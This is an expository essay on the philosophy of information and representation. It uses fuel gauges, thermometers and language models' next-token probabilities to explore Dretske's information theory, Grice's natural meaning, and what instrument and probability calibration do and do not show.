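# Indication and Representation in Calibrated Instruments and Language Models

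## What the question is and the terms it needs

Indication and representation are two ways one thing can relate to another. Smoke indicates fire because it reliably depends on fire. A map that marks a bridge represents a bridge, and it still does after the bridge collapses, although the map is then wrong. Philosophers of mind and language use this distinction to work out how physical states, in brains or machines, come to be about anything. It also applies to instruments and language models, because people rely on readings from both, and the reliability of a reading does not determine whether it represents anything.

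If a fuel gauge reads half full because its float has stuck, and the tank is nearly empty, a driver will say that the gauge is wrong. Yet the needle still matches the float's position, and a mechanic who knows about the fault can read that position from the dial. The driver is judging the reading against the level of the fuel, and it takes some argument to say where that standard comes from.

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for the words that may continue a text. For example, given the statement that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, and a choice between "True" and "False", a model might give "True" a probability of 70%. Fincher did direct the film, but who directed it does not settle whether 70% is the right number. The number could be judged by several standards, and it can meet one while failing another. One might call it wrong if only half of the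 answers to which the model gives 70% were true, or if "True" followed such statements less than 70% of the time in the text that the model learned from. One might also call it wrong if the model were really surer than 70%, supposing that a model can be sure of anything.

### Natural and non-natural meaning

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two senses of the verb "to mean". A doctor who says that a patient's spots mean measles is using what Grice called the natural sense, while a passenger who says that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full is using the non-natural sense. Grice gave five tests for telling them apart.

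| Test | "Those spots mean measles" | "Those three rings mean that the bus is full" |
|---|---|---|
| Can one add that it is not so? | No | Yes: the conductor has made a mistake |
| Does anything follow about "what is meant by" the sign? | No | Yes |
| Does it follow that somebody meant something by it? | No | Yes: the conductor did, or should have |
| Can what the sign means go in quotation marks? | No | Yes: the rings mean "the bus is full" |
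| Can one restate it with "the fact that"? | Yes: the fact that he has spots means that he has measles | No: the restatement may be true, but it makes a different claim |

The most important test here is whether one can say that a sign means something and then deny that it is so. In the natural sense, "the spots mean measles" entails that the patient has measles. If the patient turns out to have an allergy, the doctor cannot maintain that the spots meant measles although there were no measles. The doctor has to retract the remark and say that the spots meant an allergy all along and the diagnosis was wrong. The same correction is available in every such case, so a natural sign never has a false meaning. But if a bus conductor miscounts and rings the bell three times on a half-empty bus, the three rings still mean that the bus is full.

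Grice explained non-natural meaning by the intentions of speakers. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, through the audience's recognition of that intention. Drawing Mr X a picture of his wife with another man qualifies, because he will learn nothing from the drawing unless he takes it as an attempt to tell him something. Showing him a photograph of the same scene does not, because the photograph would have raised his suspicions even if he had found it by accident.

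Instruments fit this scheme badly. A needle has no intentions, and it moves because of the fuel much as spots appear because of a virus. But a driver can say that the needle means half a tank and add that the tank holds less, just as one can with the bell. Grice met a similar difficulty with traffic lights. A red light means, non-naturally, that the traffic is to stop, yet it sounds odd to say that anybody in particular meant this by it. Grice concluded only that there seemed to be "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* takes instruments that display information in conventional symbols as evidence that the line between natural signs and language is blurred, and Grice did not claim that it was sharp. For gauges and language models, the useful part of Grice's paper is the test of error, which one can apply without first deciding whether anybody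 is speaking.

### Indication, representation and credence

*Indication* is closely related to natural meaning. A state indicates a condition when it carries information about that condition by depending on it reliably. Fred Dretske, the philosopher whose work shaped most of the later discussion, used a strict sense of the term, in which the indicated condition must hold. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) remarked that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. What a state indicates also depends on *channel conditions*, the circumstances taken as fixed, such as sound wiring between a fuel tank and its gauge. When the float in the tank sticks, the gauge stops indicating the fuel level rather than indicating a false one.

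A *representation* is a state with *content*, which determines how things must be for the state to be correct. *Misrepresentation* occurs when things are not that way. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, divided what a representation does into topic and comment. A fuel gauge's topic is the tank, and its comment might be "half full". The content is also distinct from the physical thing that has it, since the needle represents the tank as half full but is not itself half full.

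According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers hold that a state can represent only if it can also misrepresent. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that representation in the full sense requires a system that uses a state in ways sensitive to what the state is about, whereas natural information exists wherever one condition varies lawfully with another. Dretske's 1984 definition is far broader. It counts as representational any system whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else, and his examples include a tachometer and a doorbell.

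A *credence* is a degree of belief. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe credences as mental states that, together with an agent's desires, causally explain what the agent does. Someone with a high credence in rain who dislikes getting wet takes an umbrella. On a rival reading, common in economics, a credence is only a construct that an observer derives from a pattern of choices. On the mental reading, every credence is a representation because it is about a proposition, but many representations are not credences. A fuel gauge, for example, might represent the tank as half full without believing anything about it.

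Instruments can represent as well as indicate, although a common simplification reserves representation for minds. A fuel gauge has the function of tracking the fuel because its makers built it to do so. An item can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged gland may still have the function of secreting a hormone. So a gauge with a stuck float can misrepresent the fuel level. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske says the same of a faulty speedometer, which can represent a car as going 100 mph when nothing is going at that speed.

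The dispute is over whose function this is. Dretske calls gauges conventional representations because their power to represent depends on human purposes, so a change in how people use them can change or abolish what they mean. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes the Weather Rock, a stone that hangs from a tree beside an Australian club. A sign explains that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. Any stone on a string would carry the same information, but people have given this one the function of indicating the weather. Müller distinguishes information that somebody could infer from a thing, representation for a person, and representation that a thing has through a function of its own, if there are such functions. The bent metal strip in a thermostat measures temperature because someone put it there to do so, and Müller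 counts it as a representation for its users. Assigned functions like this cannot explain how minds represent in the first place, because they presuppose makers and users who already have purposes.

### How a language model arrives at 70%

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. As Keeling and Street describe the process, the model turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a series of layers that adjust each list using others, and ends with a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A last step turns the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "True" scores 0.85 higher than "False", and all other tokens have negligible probability, "True" gets 70% and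 "False" gets 30%. The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that training sets in two stages. In *pretraining* the model repeatedly predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. In *post-training* developers adjust the parameters again, using examples of good answers or rewards. One common method, which *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) mentions, uses people's evaluations of the model's responses.

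The model outputs a probability that the next token is "True". Researchers often go a step further and treat this as the probability that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street point out that researchers also estimate a model's confidence in other ways. They may ask the model how confident it is and use the figure in its reply, or they may ask the question a hundred times and count the answers. If the answer is "David Fincher" 95 times, they take the model's confidence to be about 95%. These methods may not agree, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every evaluation state which signal it tests. The next-token probability is the most like a needle on a dial, since the model computes it at every step whether or not anybody asks about confidence. After pretraining alone, a probability of 70% is an estimate of how a text will continue.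 Once developers have rewarded some answers over others, the number also reflects what they rewarded.

### The instrument argument

Suppose that a model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. The instrument argument is an objection to inferring from this calibration that the model has degrees of belief and that they are good ones.

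1. An instrument can have calibrated readings.
2. An instrument with calibrated readings need not believe anything.
3. So calibrated readings can exist without belief.
4. So the calibration of a language model's probabilities does not, by itself, show that the model believes anything to any degree.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses the usual illustration, a thermometer, to explain what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls a mere source, as opposed to an informant. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might be compared with reliable clocks, which people can use to learn the time although clocks do not tell anybody anything. Thermometers and clocks do not give probabilities, and they are calibrated against a standard rather than by matching probabilities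 to frequencies. A closer parallel would be a printed table that lists how often it has rained on each day of the year. As long as the climate holds steady, the table's figures will be well calibrated even though the table has no opinion about the weather.

How far the supposition about calibration holds varies with the model and the signal. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that models with only pretraining were remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, on a measure based on repeated sampling. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercially available models and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks. But the argument already grants that the model is calibrated, so better calibration results would not answer it.

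The argument does not show that models lack credences either, since human forecasters can be calibrated and they have beliefs. Some researchers assign credences to models directly from the numbers. Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2024), with their co-authors, propose an account on which next-token probabilities alone determine how strongly a model believes something. Anyone who holds such a view must explain why the rainfall table has no beliefs about rain. The remaining question is therefore what the instrument lacks and whether a language model has it.

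The gauge has a function, so having one is not enough. The missing thing might be a function that does not come from makers and users. Developers choose what a model trains on, but no one sets its parameters by hand, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training, which retains whatever reduces prediction error, to natural selection, which retains useful traits. Another candidate is use by the system itself. Dretske observed in 1984 that when a picture of a black horse covers a hole in a wall, what it depicts makes no difference to that job. Similarly, an ordinary engine runs no differently when the fuel gauge's needle drops, and the driver, not the car, acts on the reading. For language models, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) asks whether a model internally distinguishes true claims from false ones and uses the distinction in producing its output.

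Behaviour offers some evidence on this point. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about 500 cases in each of three fields, framing the request in 16 ways for each case. One field involved deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from a model's answers to one kind of request, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's answers to the other kind. The predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. A rainfall table cannot be tested this way because it makes no decisions that its figures could explain. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what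 these models do, but they leave open whether having a belief consists in being predictable in this way.

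## Finding what a reading carries information about

A reading usually depends on several conditions. The position of a fuel gauge's needle depends on the fuel level, but also on the float, the wiring and the slope of the road. The 70% probability that a language model assigns to "True" depends on the question, the model's training text and much else. Before asking whether such a reading represents anything, one has to say which of these conditions it carries information about. Philosophers have mostly used probabilities to do this.

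They took the idea from communication theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. The theory measures the amount of information in bits. A fair coin toss yields one bit, and a fair die roll yields log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, because it reduces six equally likely outcomes to one. Engineers mostly need the average amount over everything a channel might transmit. But Dretske pointed out that the contents of signals can't be averaged, such as the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. He therefore used the theory's conditional probabilities to define what information a single signal carries.

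### Dretske's definition

In his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske held that a signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold:

- given r and k, the probability that s is F is 1;
- given k alone, the probability that s is F is less than 1.

Here s is the source, such as a tank, and F is a property of the source, such as containing fuel. The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. In Dretske's example, his own gas gauge carries the information that he has some gas left only if the probability that he has some, given the reading, is 1. The second condition excludes information the receiver already has. A driver who has just filled the tank already knows that it is not empty, so the needle does not add that information.

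One signal can carry different information to different receivers because k, what the receiver already knows, can differ between them. A chess player who knows that an opponent's knight is on one of two squares can work out exactly where it is by learning that it is not on one of them. Similarly, a needle at one quarter carries the information that 15 litres remain only to someone who knows that the tank holds 60.

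Dretske wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information, so a definition that mentions knowledge looks circular. He replied that we can trace the knowledge in k back through earlier signals to information that depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, objects that nobody seems to have worked this out in detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske's later definition of indication drops k and relies on channel conditions instead.

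### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gave three arguments for a threshold of 1, though it seems extreme. One is that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying the information that both are true, which he found unacceptable. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that a tank has fuel in it and 0.91 probable that the battery is charged. The signal would carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that there is fuel and the battery is charged.

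The next argument rests on what Dretske called the xerox principle, which he accepted: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. A probability threshold of 0.9 would violate this principle. B could have a probability of 0.91 given C, and A a probability of 0.91 given B, while the probability of A given C fell below 0.9. C would then not carry the information that A, even though both steps in the chain met the threshold.

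The last argument is that if information is what makes knowledge possible, any threshold below 1 is arbitrary. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from the contents of the bag alone that the ball is red, although the probability is 0.94. Raising the threshold does not help, because in a fair lottery with a million tickets, the holder of a losing ticket cannot know before the draw that it will lose, even though its chance of losing is 999,999 in a million. This argument applies only if information is supposed to explain knowledge, while the other two apply to any theory on which information can be combined and passed on.

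### Coincidence, nesting and channel conditions

If two rooms are both at 72°F and a thermometer in one reads 72, Dretske holds that the reading carries information only about the temperature of the thermometer's own room. The thermometer would not read 72 unless that room were at 72, and the other room's temperature does not affect it. This would be true even if the two rooms matched every day by luck. The probabilities in his definition therefore cannot be observed frequencies, because a lucky match could be perfect. Dretske took a probability of 1 to mean a lawful regularity between signal and source. Scarantino notes that Dretske relaxed this requirement in 1988, when he required only that something, lawful or otherwise, explain why a correlation persists.

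Where the connection is lawful, a signal carries several pieces of information at once. Whatever carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. By the xerox principle, if a doorbell's ringing carries the information that the button is down, then a sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing also carries the information that the button is down. In each case, Dretske called the second piece of information nested in the first. The needle's position on a working fuel gauge carries nested information about the current in a wire, the height of the float, and the volume and weight of the fuel. The meaning of a sentence does not include everything that its utterance carries information about. When Herman says that he will not come to a party, his utterance may carry the information that he speaks English, but his sentence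 does not mean that.

Strictly speaking, no instrument makes anything certain. A voltmeter's pointer carries information about a voltage only if its spring has not weakened, the resistance of its leads has not changed and nobody has tampered with it. If all of these possibilities counted, no pointer would carry any information. Dretske avoided this by treating the soundness of the spring and leads as channel conditions and giving their failure a probability of 0. He compared such failures to the dust and molecules that people ignore when they call a refrigerator empty. He admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic, and argued that everyday judgements about knowledge are too.

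One can reasonably hold only some conditions fixed. In *Information Without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) accept for the sake of argument that intact wiring is a channel condition for a doorbell. But children sometimes ring and run away, so a ring never makes it certain that a visitor is at the door. Similarly, a driver can take the wiring of a fuel gauge for granted but not the slope of the road, which tilts the fuel and shifts the float. As a result, hardly any of the signals that people and animals rely on would carry information in Dretske's sense, a difficulty Scarantino calls the Stringency Problem.

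### Why information is not yet belief

Requiring a probability of 1 rules out false information, because if the probability that the tank is half full is 1 given the reading, then the tank is half full. Dretske wanted to explain belief in terms of information, and he concluded that having a belief must take more than having a state that carries the corresponding information, since people can believe that a tank is half full when it is not.

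Beliefs are also more selective than information. Water contains oxygen as a matter of natural law, so any signal that carries the information that a glass holds water also carries the information that it holds something containing oxygen. A child can believe that the glass holds water without believing that it holds something containing oxygen. A belief also doesn't have to carry information to count as knowledge. Dretske imagines a gullible man who would believe anyone who told him there were elephants in the backyard. His belief is therefore a poor guide to whether elephants are there, but if he sees them, he knows they are there.

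Greater reliability would make a state's failures rarer, but it would not remove the first of these obstacles, which is that nothing in the definition of information makes any state count as false. Dretske's remedy was to add a role or function that a state can fail to perform. Other philosophers have looked for a weaker notion of information that might allow for error without this addition.

### Signals that only raise a probability

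Scarantino and Piccinini require only that a signal make a condition more probable than it would otherwise be. Spots carry information about measles because patients with spots are more likely to have measles than patients without them. Such information comes in degrees, and a signal can carry it even when the condition is absent. Scarantino and Piccinini still agree with Dretske that a signal carries the information *that* a visitor is at the door only if there is one, but they hold that it can carry information *about* a visitor's being there even when nobody is. They argue that explanations of behaviour rely mostly on this weaker kind of information, since animals run from sounds that only sometimes come from predators.

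One event can often occur together with another without making it more likely. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, illustrates this with Robert Rescorla's experiments on rats, which heard tones and sometimes received electric shocks. When shocks came only after tones, the rats formed the strongest association the test could show if 40% of tones were followed by a shock, and one almost as strong at 20%. But when a shock was 20% likely with or without a tone, they hardly learned to associate the two. Shocks followed tones just as often as in the other 20% condition, but the tone did not change the probability of a shock.

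Ruth Millikan's *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) argues that Dretske often used a weaker notion of information than the one he defined. In her version, a sign and what it signifies must go together for a reason, but only within some place or period. Tracks of a certain shape may indicate quail in one wood but not in the next, where pheasants leave the same tracks. Kiritani's *Proper Names and Local Information* (2008) applies the idea to fuel gauges, holding that readings on normal gauges carry information about the fuel even though some broken gauges read "full" when the tank is not.

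This raises the problem of which cases to count. A needle may be an excellent guide to the fuel in one car, a fair one across all cars of that model, and a poor one across every gauge in a scrapyard. Bar-On's *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts* reports that, by 2017, Millikan had come to count only the cases that the animal using the sign could meet in its own travels, so that something is a sign for one kind of user and perhaps not for another. Scarantino also makes information relative, but to a set of background data. He argues that, given the data, how much a signal changes a probability is an objective matter. He also allows information to rest on accidental correlations. If a receiver's data include the fact that every coin in a certain pocket is silver, the news that a coin is in that pocket carries the information that it is silver, whether or not any law connects the two. Dretske's thermometer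 could then carry information about the other room, for a receiver whose data include the fact that the two temperatures match.

Marius Usher set a more ambitious aim in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), which uses the same kind of statistics to say what a state represents. A concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it this time. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state the proposal as two conditions. A state R represents S if

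- R is more probable given S than given any other condition, and
- S is more probable given R than given any other representation.

Usher argues in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that statistical relations of this kind can account for misrepresentation without appealing to functions. If so, we could determine from a gauge's statistics what counts as a correct reading.

### A fuel gauge in numbers

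Suppose a car's tank is empty 20% of the time. The needle points to E 95% of the time when the tank is empty and 5% of the time when it is not. Over 1,000 occasions, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Needle at E | Needle elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank empty | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Tank not empty | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The tank is empty on 190 of the 230 occasions when the needle points to E, so the probability that the tank is empty given E is 190/230, or about 83%. When the needle is elsewhere, the probability is 10/770, or about 1.3%. The 83% depends on how often the tank is empty as well as on the gauge. If the tank were empty only 2% of the time, then in 1,000 readings the same gauge would point to E 19 times with an empty tank and 49 times with fuel in it, and the probability of an empty tank given E would fall to about 28%.

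*Mutual information* measures how much reading the needle reduces uncertainty about the tank on average. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no question is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits, where p is the probability of "yes". Before anyone looks at the dial, p is 0.2 and the uncertainty is about 0.72 bits. It is about 0.67 bits after a reading of E and about 0.10 bits after any other reading. The average uncertainty after a reading, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.23 × 0.67 + 0.77 × 0.10, or about 0.23 bits. The mutual information is the uncertainty before the reading minus this average, or about 0.49 bits.

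A reading of E barely changes the uncertainty, from 0.72 to 0.67 bits, because a driver who is 83% sure that the tank is empty is nearly as unsure as one who was 80% sure that it was not. But the reading does change which answer is more likely. Scarantino's measure for single signals shows this by comparing the probability of one condition before and after the signal. For an empty tank and a reading of E, it is log₂ (0.83/0.2), or about 2 bits. Mutual information, which is an average, also does not depend on the labels painted on the dial. If a mechanic swapped them so that the needle pointed to E exactly when it now points elsewhere, the mutual information would still be 0.49 bits, although drivers would call most of the readings wrong. Replacing the labels with the probabilities themselves would also leave the needle's relation to the tank unchanged.

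Dretske's definition requires a probability of 100%. A needle at E therefore does not carry the information that the tank is empty, because the probability of that is only 83%. Nor does any other reading carry the information that there is fuel, because that probability is 98.7%. One could still count the readings as carrying this information by treating the causes of the 50 misleading readings as failures of channel conditions. That is reasonable if they come from a rare fault, but not if they come from parking on hills. On the weaker accounts, E carries some information about whether the tank is empty because it raises the probability that it is from 20% to 83%.

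Whether those accounts allow error depends on what they imply about the 40 occasions when the needle points to E but the tank has fuel. Scarantino and Piccinini hold that each of these readings carries the information that the tank is probably empty. Stegmann observes that this information is true even when the tank has fuel, so there is no misinformation. Millikan holds that such a reading carries no information about an empty tank, because it did not come about in the usual way. Stegmann objects that carrying information then depends on more than correlation. The philosopher Nicholas Shea attaches information to types of state that raise a probability, and Stegmann takes this to imply that the 40 readings carry false information. If that is right, natural information can be false, and the usual way of distinguishing it from representation no longer works.

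On the first two of these views, the gauge is unreliable but no single reading is wrong. Unreliability is a property of the gauge over many occasions, and the table already describes it completely. Calling one of the 40 readings an error requires a reason to judge it by whether the tank is empty rather than by whether it is probably empty.

Usher's conditions do supply a reason. The needle is more likely to point to E when the tank is empty than when it is not (95% against 5%), and an empty tank is more likely given E than given another reading (83% against 1.3%). So E represents an empty tank, and the 40 readings are errors. If the tank were empty only 2% of the time, most E readings would be errors, but E would still represent an empty tank. The result depends, however, on which alternatives one compares. Suppose a loose connection sends the needle to E every time. The needle is then more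 likely to point to E given a loose connection (100%) than given an empty tank (95%), so E fails the first condition for representing an empty tank. It would represent a loose connection instead, however rare loose connections are.

Artiga and Sebastián raise the same objection with a biological example. Harmless drone-flies look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. If honeybees evolved to look less like typical bees, drone-flies might trigger the predator's alarm state more reliably than bees do. Under Usher's conditions, the state could then no longer represent bees, which would make it hard to explain why the predator passes up harmless food. A defender of Usher could reply about the gauge that one should compare only fuel levels, but this assumes that the gauge is about fuel, which the statistics were supposed to establish.

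### What a next-token probability carries information about

The same analysis applies when a model assigns 70% probability to "True" after the statement that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. That probability carries information about at least four things, but it is a separate question which of them, if any, it is about.

- It carries information about the prompt, the text that the model has received. If the model's weights, the parameters that training has set, are fixed, a reading of 70% rules out every prompt that would have produced a different number. It seldom identifies the prompt, because many prompts could produce 70%.
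- It carries information about the weights. For someone who knows the prompt, a reading of 70% rules out all the weights that would have given another result. In the same way, a technician who applies a known voltage to a voltmeter learns about the spring. What was a channel condition becomes the thing measured.
- It carries information about the training text and, after post-training, about what developers rewarded, because the weights depend on both. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a model trained on the opening of *Anna Karenina* learns to give a higher probability to "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own".
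- It carries information about the facts that the text reports, so far as people wrote that Fincher directed the film because he did.

The last of these is the hardest to establish, because the chain is long and each link is imperfect. The xerox principle guarantees that information survives a chain only if every link has a probability of 1. There is no such guarantee when each link only raises the probability of the next. A high number may make it more likely that the training text often affirmed a claim, and frequent affirmation may make it more likely that a claim is true, but the high number may still not make the claim more likely to be true. For popular misconceptions, which people repeat often, a high number might even make truth less likely. One therefore has to compare a model's numbers directly with the facts.

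The comparison also has to cover a class of questions, because Fincher either directed the film or did not, and we can't learn from one case whether the number varies with the truth. The same 70% might be good evidence for questions about film directors and poor evidence for questions about folk remedies. This is Millikan's problem of which cases to count. A user who knows what kind of question the model is answering has some of the background data that Scarantino's account requires.

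If an election took place after the training text ended and the prompt does not mention the result, the number cannot depend on that result. It can still carry some information about who won if the number and the result both depend on earlier conditions, such as the candidates' popularity. A barometer carries information about tomorrow's weather in this way, because its reading and the weather both depend on today's air pressure.

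## What calibration shows and what it leaves open

"Calibration" has one sense for instruments such as thermometers and fuel gauges and another for language models, and a device can be calibrated in either sense without the other. *Instrument calibration* establishes, against a standard, how an instrument's readings relate to the quantity measured. *Probability calibration* is a match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. One can check a model's probability calibration by comparing many of its stated probabilities with the facts.

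### Calibrating an instrument

Metrologists, who study measurement, distinguish an instrument's *indication* from a *measurement outcome*, as Eran Tal explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. An indication is the instrument's bare reading, such as the digits on a display or the position of a needle. Dretske uses the word differently, since a gauge with a stuck float still gives an indication in the metrologists' sense but not in his. A measurement outcome is a conclusion about the object being measured, usually with a unit and an uncertainty, for example that it has a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. For a fuel gauge, the needle's angle is the indication, and "the tank holds 30 ± 3 litres" is an outcome.

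Inferring an outcome from a reading requires a model of the measurement, a simplified description of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings affect one another. Two mechanics who look at the same needle can reach different outcomes if only one of them allows for the slope of the road. An outcome is a claim, so it can be false. But a person makes that claim, so the fact that it can be false does not show that the needle has any content of its own.

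Calibration supplies part of the model. JCGM, a joint committee of international organisations that publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step is to compare the instrument's readings with known values from a measurement standard, taking account of the uncertainty in both. The second is to use that comparison to derive a rule for converting a reading into a result. *Calibration* (Tal 2017) describes the product as a reliable relation between the final states of a measurement process and features of the objects being measured.

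*Calibration of a thermometer (GUM H3)*, from the documentation of GTC, a software package for measurement uncertainty, gives an example in which someone checks a thermometer at 11 points and fits a straight line to the corrections its readings need. The fitted correction is −0.1712 °C at a reading of 20 °C and rises by 0.00218 °C for each further degree, so at a reading of 30 °C it is −0.1712 + 10 × 0.00218 = −0.1494 °C. The thermometer therefore reads about 0.15 °C too high at that point, and the corrected temperature is 29.8506 °C. The correction has a standard uncertainty of 0.0041 °C, because 11 imperfect comparisons do not determine the line exactly. ASTM, a standards organisation, says that no correction can be complete, because nobody knows an instrument's systematic error perfectly.

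Calibrating the thermometer does not change it. It still reads 30 °C in a bath at 29.85 °C, and the correction exists only in a table or formula that its users keep. Metrologists use a separate term, adjustment, for altering the instrument so that it reads differently.

Calibration also depends on a prior choice of which quantity the instrument measures. ASTM defines a thermometer's error as its reading minus a true value of "the corresponding input quantity", and somebody has to decide which quantity corresponds. A technician could calibrate a fuel gauge's needle against the volume of fuel, the height of the float or the voltage in a wire, and each would give a different table of corrections. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the next edition of the standard vocabulary, defines terms such as measurement error by comparison with a reference value, and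 counts true values as only one kind of reference value. Calibration can show that a reading is wrong about the fuel by three litres only because people have chosen the volume of fuel as the reference.

### Calibrating probabilities

A different standard applies to probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. At a minimum, the average forecast should equal the overall share of rainy days. One can also require that, on days when the forecast was above some threshold, such as 50%, the average forecast match the share of those days that were rainy. In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid set the stricter requirement that, for every probability the forecaster uses, it must rain on that fraction of the days given that probability.

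The usual measure of failure is *calibration error*. One groups the predictions by stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions with the stated probability pₖ, fₖ is the fraction of them that came true, and N is the total number of predictions. When a system states many different probabilities, researchers pool predictions whose probabilities are close together.

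The fuel gauge shows how little calibration depends on the device. Over 1,000 occasions, the needle pointed to E 230 times, and the tank was empty on 190 of those. The needle pointed elsewhere 770 times, and the tank was empty on 10 of those. If a mechanic with these records paints "83% empty" over the E and "1.3% empty" over the rest of the dial, the gauge will give perfectly calibrated probabilities, apart from rounding, with no change to its mechanism.

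The mechanic could instead disconnect the needle and print "20% empty" across the whole dial. The tank is empty on 200 of the 1,000 occasions, so this display is also perfectly calibrated, although it carries no information about the fuel on any particular day. Alternatively, the mechanic could leave the needle connected and paint "99% empty" over the E and "0% empty" over the rest. The calibration error would then be 0.23 × |0.99 − 0.826| + 0.77 × |0 − 0.013|, or about 4.8 percentage points. The readings would be as informative as before, because a driver who knew the true frequencies could translate the labels back into them.

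| Labels on the dial | How often the tank is empty at each label | Calibration error | Information about the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "83%" and "1.3%" | 83% and 1.3% | 0 | 0.49 bits |
| "20%" everywhere | 20% | 0 | 0 bits |
| "99%" and "0%" | 83% and 1.3% | 4.8 points | 0.49 bits |

Probability calibration is therefore a fact about labels and frequencies. Anyone with good records can calibrate or miscalibrate any device by changing its labels.

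The frequencies can also change while the labels and the mechanism stay the same. If the car passes to a driver who seldom lets the tank run dry, the dial's "83%" becomes far too high. Calibration can hold overall and still fail in every subset of the readings. Suppose that 80 of the 230 readings at E occur on hills, where the tank is empty half the time, and the other 150 occur on level ground, where it is always empty. The label is right for the 230 readings together, but much too high on hills and too low on level ground.

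Calibration does not give a reason to call a single reading wrong. If the dial reads "83% empty", meaning an 83% chance that the tank is empty, and the tank has fuel in it, this is one of the 17 cases in 100 where fuel is expected. By contrast, each of the thermometer's readings near 30 °C is wrong, because it is about 0.15 °C too high. Single probabilities can be scored, but this requires a standard beyond calibration.

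### Measurements of language models

A person counted the empty tanks and painted the labels on the gauge. Nobody does this for a language model's next-token probabilities, so any calibration in them is surprising.

Early tests used multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where the answer is a single token, such as "B", and the model's probability for that token can serve as its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues cite studies, including 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and others, in which larger models were better calibrated on such questions. They cite the same work and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that training on human feedback often makes calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from the GPT-4 report that compare the model's probabilities for the options A to D with how often those options were correct. The charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after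 pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards.

Most answers take more than one token, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model assigns a separate probability to each. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, often using another language model. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the reference answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two collections of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, with up to 10,000 questions from each. The models had from half a billion to 72 billion parameters and came from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral.

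Nearly all the models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is lower. Good calibration therefore does not show that a model has much information about the answers, just as it does not show that the dial marked "20%" everywhere carries any information about the fuel.

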